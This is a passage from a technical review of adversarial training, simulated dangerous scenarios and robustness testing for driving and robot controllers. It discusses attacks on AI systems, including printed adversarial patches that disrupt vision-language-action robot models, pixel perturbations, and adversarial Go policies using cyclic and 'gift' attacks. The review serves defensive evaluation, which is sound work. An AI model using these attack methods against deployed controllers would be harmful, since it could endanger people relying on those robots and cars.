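- A transient error is an isolated wrong decision. The loss exceeds η at one input but stays below it at every other input within a small distance ε.
- A conditional error covers a set of situations. The average loss exceeds η inside the set and stays below it elsewhere, as it would for a car that steers badly only in tunnels.
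- A systematic error covers everything. The loss exceeds η on every input, for example because the steering always pulls to one side.

Transient errors produce short runs of wrong decisions, so L is close to 1 in the formula for harmful failures per hour. A conditional error lasts as long as the car is in the tunnel.

### Safety-domain training and its theorem

Adversarial training protects a small region around each training example. An engineer may want to protect a different kind of region, such as every laser scan that shows an object directly ahead. Lechner and colleagues call their generalisation safety-domain training. The engineer specifies sets of inputs, D₁ to D_k, and an acceptable answer zᵢ for each set. Training then aims to:

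minimise over θ: average of L(f(x), y) + λ × average over i of [ max over x in Dᵢ of L(f(x), zᵢ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training data, and λ sets the weight of the safety requirements. Adversarial training is the special case in which the first term is absent and each domain contains the permitted changes to one training image. The training program can estimate the maximum with a gradient attack, which gives no guarantee, or calculate an upper bound on the loss across the whole domain. If it uses bounds, training stops only when the worst loss in every domain is at most a chosen value, δ.

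Their theorem says that such a network does at least as well inside the domains as outside them:

expected loss inside the domains ≤ δ ≤ expected loss outside the domains

The proof is short. Inside the domains the loss cannot exceed δ, because training would otherwise have continued. The claim about what happens outside the domains is close to an assumption, because the researchers assume that the training loss is at least δ and that the network does no better on new data than on its training data. The proof also has a gap, because it needs the first of the two terms above to be at least δ on its own, but the researchers assume this only of their sum.

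A bigger limitation is that the theorem only compares a single network's performance inside and outside the domains. The network might do better inside them than outside and still do no worse outside than an ordinary network, in which case the training has done no damage. To argue that the training does cause damage, the researchers also assume that a network's loss on an example does not depend on examples more than some distance K away, and that retraining leaves the expected loss on each example about the same. They infer that any added errors must lie just outside the edges of the domains.

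That conclusion follows mostly from the assumption about distance, and real driving networks can violate the assumption about retraining, as Codevilla and colleagues found when they retrained theirs. The theory is more useful for predicting where errors will occur. Training a robot to obey a rule about obstacles should cause failures in situations that resemble obstacles, while adversarial training should cause scattered errors, because its domains are scattered across all the data.

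### A robot that follows its operator

The robot in the experiment follows a person at a distance of about one metre. The operator switches it on and off with gestures, which one neural network classifies from camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle". While the robot is on, a second network converts a laser scan of 541 distances into one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "left backward". Nothing corrects these commands, so the robot's behaviour depends entirely on the two networks.

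For gesture recognition, the researchers adapted ResNet50, a standard image network, using 1,825 images and a one-step attack. They then tested each version of the robot in seven scenarios, including one in direct sunlight and one with the operator in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off.

| Attack budget in training (of 255) | Training images classified correctly under attack | Clean validation accuracy | Misread gestures |
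|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

A budget of 1 lowered accuracy by almost six points without causing any more misread gestures. A budget of 2, which allows only changes that people still can't see, made the robot unreliable. The 18 errors occurred across all seven scenarios, as the theory predicts, and Lechner and colleagues classify them as transient. Even a transient error can have lasting effects on this robot, because one misread gesture changes its mode until another gesture changes it back. Requiring the same gesture to be read in several consecutive frames would remove many such errors.

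The network trained with a budget of 2 also failed at its training task. It classified only 32.5% of its training images correctly under attack, whereas answering "idle" every time would have scored about 45%, based on the class sizes in Lechner and colleagues' 2022 follow-up. One likely reason is that the researchers retrained only the last few layers. The earlier layers came from ordinary training and probably passed on the effects of small changes to the image. This part of the experiment is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training done well.

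The safety requirement for the laser network was that it must never drive forward when an object is close in front. The researchers enforced this at three levels of strictness, using bounds that make the protection mathematically certain.

| Level | Scans on which the network must never answer "forward" | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
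| 1 | Three neighbouring rays in front under 20 cm, all others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray in front under 20 cm, all others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One ray in front under 20 cm, all others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the unprotected network passed every scenario. Altering its laser scan could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot. The other three networks were provably immune to this attack, but each failed at least one scenario. At level 1 the robot failed to get around some boxes and along a narrow hallway, and at level 2 it also failed to pass through a gate. All these failures happened while it was driving forward, near the edge of the safety domain, which again fits the theory.

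The paradox arises because an attacker has to search for a scan that fools the unprotected network, and nothing like it came up in the seven scenarios. Meanwhile, the guarantee covers a vast number of scans that no real room would produce. At level 2, a single short reading must override the other 540, even if those show an operator walking away across an open floor. At level 3, the network could not learn even its training data, on which its accuracy was 57.3%, down from 97.1% at level 2. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce the same rule without changing the network, by blocking "forward" whenever a ray in front reads less than 20 cm.

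The experiment also produced few results. If each scenario is a single pass or fail, a difference as large as that between seven passes and five would arise by chance almost half the time, and one as large as that between seven and none about once in 1,700 times. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the strictest requirement ruined the robot's performance, but weak evidence that the mildest one harmed it. It also records only whether the robot completed each scenario, so a robot that stopped short counts the same as one that hit a box.

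### Larger networks and unfamiliar seasons

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer methods would change the earlier conclusion. They trained 456 models for three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and adversarial weight perturbation.

The driving task is the most relevant to cars. Each network learned to estimate the road's curvature from camera images, using recordings of a human driver on a test track in summer and winter. The researchers trained every design with budgets from 0 to 8. Each trained network then drove in closed loop in the VISTA simulator, 100 times each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. Autumn and night were not in the training data. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

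Most of the normally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. After heavy adversarial training, none of the networks could drive safely even in those seasons, although the larger convolutional network and the vision transformer did better than the rest. No adversarially trained network coped in autumn or at night, and the harm from the training was especially clear in autumn. This is direct evidence against using adversarial training to prepare a car for unfamiliar weather. The networks apparently learned nothing useful about fallen leaves or darkness from small changes to each pixel, and the training may have removed cues that would have helped.

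The gesture results were much better, because this time the researchers retrained every layer. They measured accuracy without an attack on 459 newly collected images, and robust accuracy on the validation images with an attack budget of 8. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small (22 million weights) | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
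| ResNet50 (24 million) | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Budget 8 with weight perturbation | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Adversarial training with weight perturbation does not appear to have reduced the accuracy of ViT-Large, the largest vision transformer tested. Its accuracy was three points higher than with ordinary training, although results varied by about three points between training runs. This result depended on both model size and method, since the same method ruined ResNet50's performance and ViT-Large itself failed at a budget of 8 without weight perturbation.

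Lechner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the lost accuracy outweighs the benefits of the new methods by an order of magnitude. That is hard to reconcile with their best gesture network. Compared with the best normal one, it lost 5.2 points on unaltered images and gained 88.9 under attack. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on a, the share of images that an attacker alters. The two networks make equally many errors when:

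a × 88.9 = (1 − a) × 5.2

This gives a = 5.5%, or about one image in 18. A robot that has a smaller share of its images attacked would make fewer errors with the normal network. The calculation is rough, because the two accuracies come from different sets of images and the attack was simpler than AutoAttack, which might have found more failures. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, whereas an attacker would choose the moment when an error does most harm.

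The researchers did not run this gesture network on the robot. They say that earlier tests on the robot imply a minimum accuracy of about 90%, but in their tables they treat 80% as acceptable. The network's 88.9% falls just short of the first standard and meets the second. They also did not try the successful combination on the driving task. The largest driving network had only 7.7 million weights, and they applied weight perturbation only to a smaller one. The driving result may therefore be partly specific to small networks trained on one track by one group.

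Size helped the laser network with a guarantee much less, as making it 16 times as large raised its accuracy by about two percentage points at levels 2 and 3. No version with a guarantee reached 80% accuracy, while ordinary training reached about 85%.

### Policies trained by reinforcement

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) found a similar weakness in networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari video games. She compared ordinary networks with networks trained by two leading adversarial methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. She measured how much of its score each network lost when she changed the picture without using the network's weights, such as by brightening it or rotating it a few degrees.

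*Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* reports that adversarially trained networks playing Atari games are more sensitive than ordinary ones to natural changes in the image, such as brightness and rotation. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made an adversarially trained network lose almost its whole score but hardly affected an ordinary one. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe* also reports that adversarially trained policies generalise less well than standard ones.

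Korkmaz attributes the effect to spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Pixel attacks mostly add fine, high-frequency detail, so training against them leaves a network vulnerable to broad changes, such as an increase in overall brightness. Her earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), found that the smallest changes that fool adversarially trained networks are concentrated at lower frequencies. Dong Yin's results with corrupted photographs fit this explanation.

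Adversarial training did not always do harm, even in Korkmaz's own data. When she blurred the picture in the game Bank Heist, the SA-DDQN network lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary one lost 98%. Most of the other changes, at strengths she had chosen to defeat ordinary networks, defeated all three kinds of network. The evidence that adversarial training makes things worse comes mainly from milder changes, which a robot would meet more often. However, Atari games are very different from robots' tasks, and an outdoor robot's training data would normally include many levels of brightness.

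### Retraining a complete driving model

Zhang and colleagues designed their module-wise adversarial training for jointly trained driving models such as UniAD and VAD. It adds adversarial noise to the signals between a model's stages as well as to the camera image, and works as follows:

1. Start from a model that can already drive.
2. Use a five-step gradient attack to find noise for the input of every stage. The attack maximises the combined loss of all the stages, because noise that harms only one stage may not harm the final plan.
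3. Update the model's weights to reduce the combined loss in the presence of this noise.
4. Every 100 batches, adjust how much each stage's loss counts, according to how quickly it has been changing.

One pass through the data took a day for UniAD, and the researchers stopped after three passes. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

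| Model | Training | Error without attack | Error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Ordinary | 1.08 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD | Module-wise adversarial | 1.28 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD | Ordinary | 0.73 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD | Module-wise adversarial | 1.08 m | 1.24 m |

Retraining reduced UniAD's error considerably under attack and increased it moderately in normal use. The four simpler adversarial methods in the comparison increased its normal-use error more, to between 1.38 and 1.46 metres. Retraining was a poor trade for VAD, adding 35 cm to its error in normal use and removing 11 cm under the strongest attack. The original VAD had a smaller error under two of the six attacks than the retrained version had with no attack.

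The retrained VAD was more accurate under some attacks than under none. Its error was 0.73 metres or less when the attacker had to transfer noise from another ordinary model, but 1.08 metres without an attack. Either one of these figures is wrong or the model has come to depend on the noise it trained with.

Zhang and colleagues also tested six natural disturbances, including snow, frost and low contrast, and found that their method reduced the error by 0.15 metres on average. This contrasts with the autumn and night results of 2022. However, the test was open-loop and used nuScenes, where VAD's plans depend little on its cameras. A small change in planned distance from the human path is weak evidence of whether the car would stay on the road in snow.

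Their closed-loop test, in the CARLA simulator, doesn't show whether retraining harms driving when there is no attack, because it didn't include a run of the retrained models without one. UniAD's driving score was 39.4 without an attack, 37.9 with one, and 38.9 with one after retraining. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6 under attack. After retraining, its score under attack was 35.4 according to the results table but 26.9 according to the text. Both models also drove poorly before any attack or retraining, each handling emergency braking successfully only 14.5% of the time.

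### Robot models with broad pretraining

Recent work on vision-language-action models reports much smaller losses. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a patch that disrupts a model's internal representation of the scene and its match with the instruction. It also introduced a defence, which is adversarial training of the image-processing part alone. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied that defence to three models, with 500 attempts per condition on LIBERO's simulated tasks, which include the sets "Goal" and "Long".

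| Model and task set | Success without patch, before → after training | Success with patch, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 60.4% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% → 51.0% | 0.0% → 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% → 96.4% | 22.2% → 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% → 92.2% | 49.6% → 89.4% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% → 78.6% | 32.8% → 72.6% |

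The losses without a patch were only 0.6 to 2.8 points, so some may be due to chance. The gains under attack are real but less general than they appear in the table, because the attacker had designed the patches for the original models. When Zhang and colleagues designed new patches for the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, its success fell from 96.2% to 85.4% on Goal and from 85.2% to 43.8% on Long. Against a different kind of attack that diverts the model's attention, the retrained OpenVLA succeeded 2.8% and 1.0% of the time. Another training method, SARF, raised those figures to 73.0% and 43.2%, so what the model could resist depended largely on which attack was used in training.

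The group also found a way to avoid repeating the training for every task. They recorded how adversarial training had changed the weights on two task sets, averaged the changes, rescaled them and added them to a model for a third set. OpenVLA-OFT then resisted the original patches almost as well as it did after adversarial training on the third set itself. On a real robot arm running π0, printed patches cut average success over four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%. Adversarial training for each task raised it to 48.5%, and transferred weight changes raised it to 45.8%. The group did not report how often the protected arms succeeded without a patch, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the protection reduces normal performance on real hardware.

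*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) aimed to make models robust to ordinary faults as well as attacks. It kept the ordinary loss and added two penalties, one for the worst small error in the actions and one for disturbed inputs. For the inputs, an algorithm repeatedly chose the type of disturbance that was currently doing the most harm, and a gradient attack added noise with a budget of 8. π0's average success over 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while its success without a disturbance fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. Choosing the disturbances at random gave no overall gain.

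Most of the improvement was in the kinds of disturbance that the training covered. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels, but only from 37.1% to 40.8% with an external force on the arm, which the training did not include. On a real arm that had learned to pick up a bowl from 25 demonstrations, success under disturbances rose from 37.5% to 92.5%. Adding more ordinary demonstrations did not match this, as π0 still reached only 65% with 100 of them.

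A developer can also choose the wrong changes to train on. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) protected a small model, SmolVLA, against coloured spotlights by training it on images with widely varied colours. In simulation, the worst spotlight reduced the unprotected model's success to zero, while the protected model performed about as well as before. But the protected model had learned to ignore colour, and it did equally well on black-and-white images. When a real arm had to pick up the red or the blue ball as instructed, the protected model succeeded 48.8% of the time under normal light, about what guessing would give, compared with 78.8% for the unprotected model.

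Changing the hue of a red ball can make it blue, which changes the correct action but not the training label. When Watanabe and colleagues varied brightness and saturation but left hue alone, success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. With a larger model, π0.5, this version did little better than the unprotected model in normal light, mainly because both often chose the wrong colour. The researchers call their method adversarial training, but they sampled the changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones, so the result is a warning more about which changes to permit than about how to search them.

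These models lost less than Lechner's, possibly because they are larger, have broad pretraining, and were fine-tuned for particular attacks, in some cases with the ordinary training loss still in place. The success of the largest gesture network suggests that size and pretraining matter, but no experiment has separated their effects from those of the other differences. The patch experiments also did not test the retrained models in unfamiliar natural conditions, where adversarial training did the most damage to Lechner's driving networks.

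### Deciding whether to use it

Adversarial training makes sense for a robot when someone could plausibly put a patch or a light in its view, the model is large and pretrained, and a simple check outside the network cannot prevent the harm. It is a poor remedy for unfamiliar weather or rare events. A developer who decides to try it could proceed as follows:

1. Measure the ordinary controller first, in closed loop and without an attack, in familiar conditions and in some kept out of the training data, such as another season or night. Train it several times with different random seeds to see how much the results vary.
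2. List the changes the controller should resist, and confirm that the right action stays the same under each of them. For a patch, the relevant limits are its size and position, since it may change the pixels it covers completely.
3. For small changes to every pixel, begin with a budget of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and then try 2. Keep the ordinary loss as part of the objective, and retrain the whole image-processing part of the network.
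4. Move to 4 or 8 only if the smaller budgets do no harm, and add weight perturbation. More is not always safer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on UniAD, image noise at twice their chosen training budget left the model less robust to attack.
5. Run the old and new controllers on the same routes from the same starting points, without an attack. Record crashes, failed tasks, human takeovers, needless stops and the longest run of wrong decisions.
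6. Attack the new controller with changes designed for it, and with a kind of attack that its training did not include.

The unattacked runs in step 5 show whether the training has done harm. Failures that recur in one place or condition across several seeds suggest a conditional error, which an overall average can hide. Scattered wrong frames suggest transient errors, and a constant offset in steering or speed suggests a systematic one. Testing with black-and-white images, or with one camera blanked at a time, can show whether the controller has stopped using information it needs.

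The developer should set a limit beforehand on how much failures without an attack may increase in each condition, and reject the new controller if the increase exceeds that limit, however well the controller resists attacks. Checking this takes many runs. A controller that completes 200 runs without a crash could still have a true crash rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The developer needs about 2,300 runs of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the crash rate from 1% to 2%.

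## Training on simulated dangerous situations

Developers can also search for traffic situations that make the controller fail, such as a car cutting in at the worst moment, without altering the camera images. They then train the controller on those situations. The controller may need to handle a cut-in during ordinary driving, so learning the correct response should be less likely to harm normal driving than training on pixel attacks.

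### The curse of rarity

Recorded driving contains very few dangerous moments. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International gives the US average as one crash about every 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of those crashes involve a tree. At those rates, a fleet would drive about 840 million miles for each collision with a tree.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the scarcity of dangerous examples is only part of the problem, because ordinary data also drown them out. If hardly any samples in a training batch bear on safety, the gradient calculated from it is mostly noise.

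Suppose one sample in 100,000 is dangerous. For a particular weight in the network, every dangerous sample gives a slope of +1, while ordinary samples give +1 or −1 at random and cancel out in the long run. The true average slope is then 0.00001. An average over n samples has a random error of about 1/√n. For a batch of 1,000, the error is about 0.03, or roughly 3,000 times the true average slope, and about 99 in 100 such batches contain no dangerous sample. To reduce the error to a tenth of the true average slope, the program would have to average over a trillion samples.

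Now suppose that the program counts the slope of every ordinary sample as zero. The long-run average stays the same, but the error falls to √(0.00001/n), and ten million samples are enough. About 100 of them will be dangerous. Liu and Feng prove the general result for events that make up a share p of the data:

variance using all samples ≥ (1 ÷ p) × variance using only the dangerous ones

The proof assumes that the slopes from ordinary samples average zero, and that individual slopes are typically as large in ordinary samples as in dangerous ones. The first assumption doesn't fit a controller that is still learning ordinary driving. It roughly fits one that has finished learning it, but training that controller only on emergencies could soon spoil its ordinary driving, so developers need to keep some ordinary driving data in the training set.

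A developer who discards ordinary samples still has to collect ten million samples. Liu and Feng explain in a 2022 preprint that training needs near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn which actions prevented a crash. As a controller improves, its failures become rarer and therefore harder to collect. Simulation can produce dangerous situations on demand.

ChauffeurNet, which Waymo researchers described in 2018, was an early attempt. It planned a car's path from a top-down drawing of the road and the objects around it. Imitating about 30 million examples of good driving did not make it reliable, so the researchers created examples of mistakes by shifting the recorded car off its path. Some of these examples ended in a collision or off the road, and the researchers added penalties for those outcomes to the loss. However, they generated the mistakes with a fixed procedure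 that did not take into account the network's current errors.

### Making crashes frequent enough to count

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic instead of the car so that they could measure the car's crash rate without simulating hundreds of millions of uneventful drives.

If a car crashes in a share p of simulated drives, the crash rate measured over N drives has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ N. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) starts from this standard result. By this formula, measuring p to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 ÷ p drives. One of Feng's simulated cars crashed in 1.58 of every ten million 400-metre drives in natural traffic, so measuring its crash rate that precisely required 190 million drives.

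Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous manoeuvres more common and counting each resulting crash for less:

estimated crash rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over crashes of [ P(x) ÷ q(x) ]

Here n is the number of drives, P(x) is the probability that natural traffic would behave as it did in drive x, and q(x) is the same probability in the altered simulation. Suppose a certain cut-in occurs naturally in one drive in 100,000, and the tester makes it occur in half of all drives. Each crash it causes then counts as 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002 of a crash. If 200 drives produce 100 cut-ins and 30 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 30 × 0.00002 ÷ 200, or three per million drives. Plain simulation would need about ten million drives for similar precision.

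Choosing q is much harder when many cars each make a decision every tenth of a second. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network that controls the surrounding cars, with a reward for reducing the variance of the estimate. The cars behave naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move with a learned probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because of the curse of rarity. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, it began to learn after the researchers removed the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was imminent.

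The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of drives, about 20,000 times the natural rate. This cut the number of drives needed from 190 million to 91,000, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up is smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes carry unequal weights, so the estimate needs about 290 of them instead of 30. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was 940 times. The group also tested a real Lincoln car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The tests took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and they calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

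The group checked the method by running 234 million drives in natural traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed. This is good evidence that the method estimates crash rates correctly in simulation, but its accuracy for the real world also depends on P. If real drivers cut in three times as often as in the simulation, the true rate of cut-in crashes is three times the estimate.

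The formula also requires q to give a nonzero probability to every drive that could end in a crash. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that estimating a failure rate often means sampling several distinct kinds of failure, whereas a search for the highest reward can settle on one. When Feng and colleagues trained their traffic with a more common method, the traffic caused more and more crashes, but their estimate of the crash rate was too low. Their scenarios varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so they contained no crashes caused by fog or by a pedestrian the cameras missed.

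### Training the driver against adversarial traffic

Feng and colleagues left it to later work to train the tested car on the near misses they had generated. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training, did train the driver. Their objective resembles the one for images, except that the adversary chooses the traffic:

maximise over π: [ min over f in F of J(π, f) ]

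J is the total reward that controller π can expect in traffic f, with points for progress and a penalty for collisions. F is the set of realistic traffic. The method works as follows:

1. Take a nine-second recording of real traffic and keep the first second.
2. Use a motion predictor, trained on real traffic, to propose 32 paths for one nearby car, each with a probability.
3. Compare each path with the controller's last five drives through the scene. A path scores highly if it is probable and would have hit the controller's car, especially early on.
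4. Replay the scene with the highest-scoring path, let the controller drive through it, and update the controller's weights.
5. Store the new drive, so that the next search in this scene is aimed at the controller's current behaviour.

Choosing a path takes about three seconds. The best earlier method took two and a half minutes, which would have been too slow for thousands of training runs. The controllers steered by simulated laser readings. The researchers trained them on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others.

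| Traffic used in training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Share of route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks updated during training (CAT) | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

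CAT reduced crashes in ordinary recorded traffic by a third with almost no loss of progress, whereas most adversarial training on images worsens performance on ordinary inputs. Training on hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but it made the controller so cautious that it completed about ten percentage points less of its route, which shows why scenarios must be plausible.

A controller that crashes in 13% of ordinary scenes is still far from usable. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, since the replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the controller does. The adversarial test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes. Each had one hostile car and no hostile pedestrians or cyclists, so the results are little evidence of how the controller would handle other kinds of danger.

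A training scenario should also be solvable, meaning that some action would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. CAT searches for collisions with the controller's past drives but does not check whether a different drive would have been safe. In one of Feng's simulations, three cars boxed in the tested car until it crashed. Importance sampling gives such a scene almost no weight, but training without weights counts it as much as any other example, and the controller may learn to avoid traffic altogether. A developer could filter out unsolvable scenes by giving a planner the attacker's path in advance and discarding any scene in which the planner finds no better response.

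### Learned world simulators

A camera-based controller trained in simulation needs realistic images that change as it steers. Developers increasingly generate these images with world models, networks that learn from video to predict what a car's sensors will record next, given what the car does.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce camera images and laser measurements. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a real encounter to see what would have happened if the car had not yielded. Because Genie 3 was trained on a wide range of videos, the simulator can generate scenes the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how Waymo trains its driving model by reinforcement learning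 in simulation, where a separate model, the Critic, helps to evaluate the driving.

Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates consistent views from several cameras, in both common and rare situations. Its successor, GAIA-3, is meant for testing as well. According to Wayve, early studies found that simulated tests with GAIA-3 closely matched results on the road (*Autonomous Vehicle International*). *TeraSim-World* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines a world model with a search for dangerous traffic. It takes a real map, simulates traffic on it, adds hostile behaviour, and uses a video model to render the scene as a car's cameras would see it.

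Published results suggest that training in such simulators reduces collisions, at least in simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after an end-to-end controller was trained in a learned simulator, but the tests were also simulated. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine*, a project with Huawei, reduced collisions by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. A car with the retrained controller then drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a human takeover. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with an average of one takeover every 67 km, so it can't confirm the improvement.

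World models are most useful for simulating situations that no car has recorded, and nobody can therefore compare those simulations with reality. Genie 3 has probably learned from videos what an elephant looks like, but Waymo presumably has few or no recordings of how one reflects laser light or reacts to an approaching car. Simulation errors can also mislead training. If simulated tyres grip snow too well, reinforcement learning will favour driving too fast on snow, and tests in the same simulator will not reveal the problem.

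Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Developers could partly fill this gap by withholding recordings of real near misses from the simulator's training data and checking whether it predicts how they unfolded. Waymo itself writes that "no amount of simulation" can replicate what its cars meet when they drive without a human. Engineers can easily add new hazards through written instructions, but they still have to think of each one, such as an elephant, themselves.

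### Go programs and the next adversary

A controller that has learned to handle every failure found by one search may still fail in ways that a new search would find. The clearest measurements of this come from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it loses to human amateurs.

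The adversary wins with a "cyclic attack", in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts have used the same attack to beat several superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had already begun to include positions from the attack in the program's training. For the second, the researchers trained another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the program learned to resist it. For the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. They then trained new adversaries against each defence. The table gives the number of search steps the defending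 program used for each move. KataGo needs about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, late 2023, trained on attack positions | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, late 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
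| KataGo, May 2024, trained on further positions | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version trained for nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Version trained for nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Version trained for nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

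The defences worked against the adversaries used in training. KataGo's retrained version never lost to the original adversary, and in the nine-round series the program soon learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games. But new attacks took little computation. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture, took 6% of the computation used to train the program it beat. The separately trained cyclic attack took less than 5%, but it nearly always failed once the program searched more deeply, so the nine rounds had given some protection.

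Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. People find all of them about equally easy to defend against. The programs had learned to handle the rings they had trained on, but could not reliably handle others.

Later work found similar problems outside Go. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 versions of one attack and found that the strongest versions differed greatly between defences. Reusing an old attack can therefore make a new controller look more robust than it is, as it did with the patches for robot arms. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied several agents sharing an environment. Retrained agents lost their robustness when the number of attackers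 changed and the attackers were retrained.

The win rates in Go can't be used to estimate how often a car would crash. Other drivers are rarely trying to cause a collision, and hazards such as fallen trees do not adapt when a car learns to avoid them. The Go adversaries could also query the defending program's network on any position and train against it without limit, which would be difficult with a production car. A car can often slow down when its software is uncertain, while a Go program has no comparable way to limit the damage.

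Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been the easier problem in other respects. The adversary has few legal moves, and the game doesn't force a trade-off between playing well and playing robustly. The rules also provide a perfect simulator, and the programs were already far better than people. The most worrying result for driving is that the programs failed to generalise from one ring to the next, because overturned lorries also differ from one another. A developer who has trained a controller on simulated lorries should therefore search again for crashes, using a generator not used in training, and weight the failures it finds by how often such situations occur on real roads.

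## Adding guards, structure and proofs around the network

Retraining can make a network's failures rarer, but a new search may still find more. Engineers in other fields build reliable machines from unreliable parts by proving limits on what a part can do or by adding other parts that catch its errors. Both methods work for neural networks to some extent, and both require someone to state exactly what counts as an error.

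### Proving bounds on a network's output

A network that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after a 200-step gradient attack with ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. Verification replaces the search for such changes with a calculation that covers every permitted input at once.

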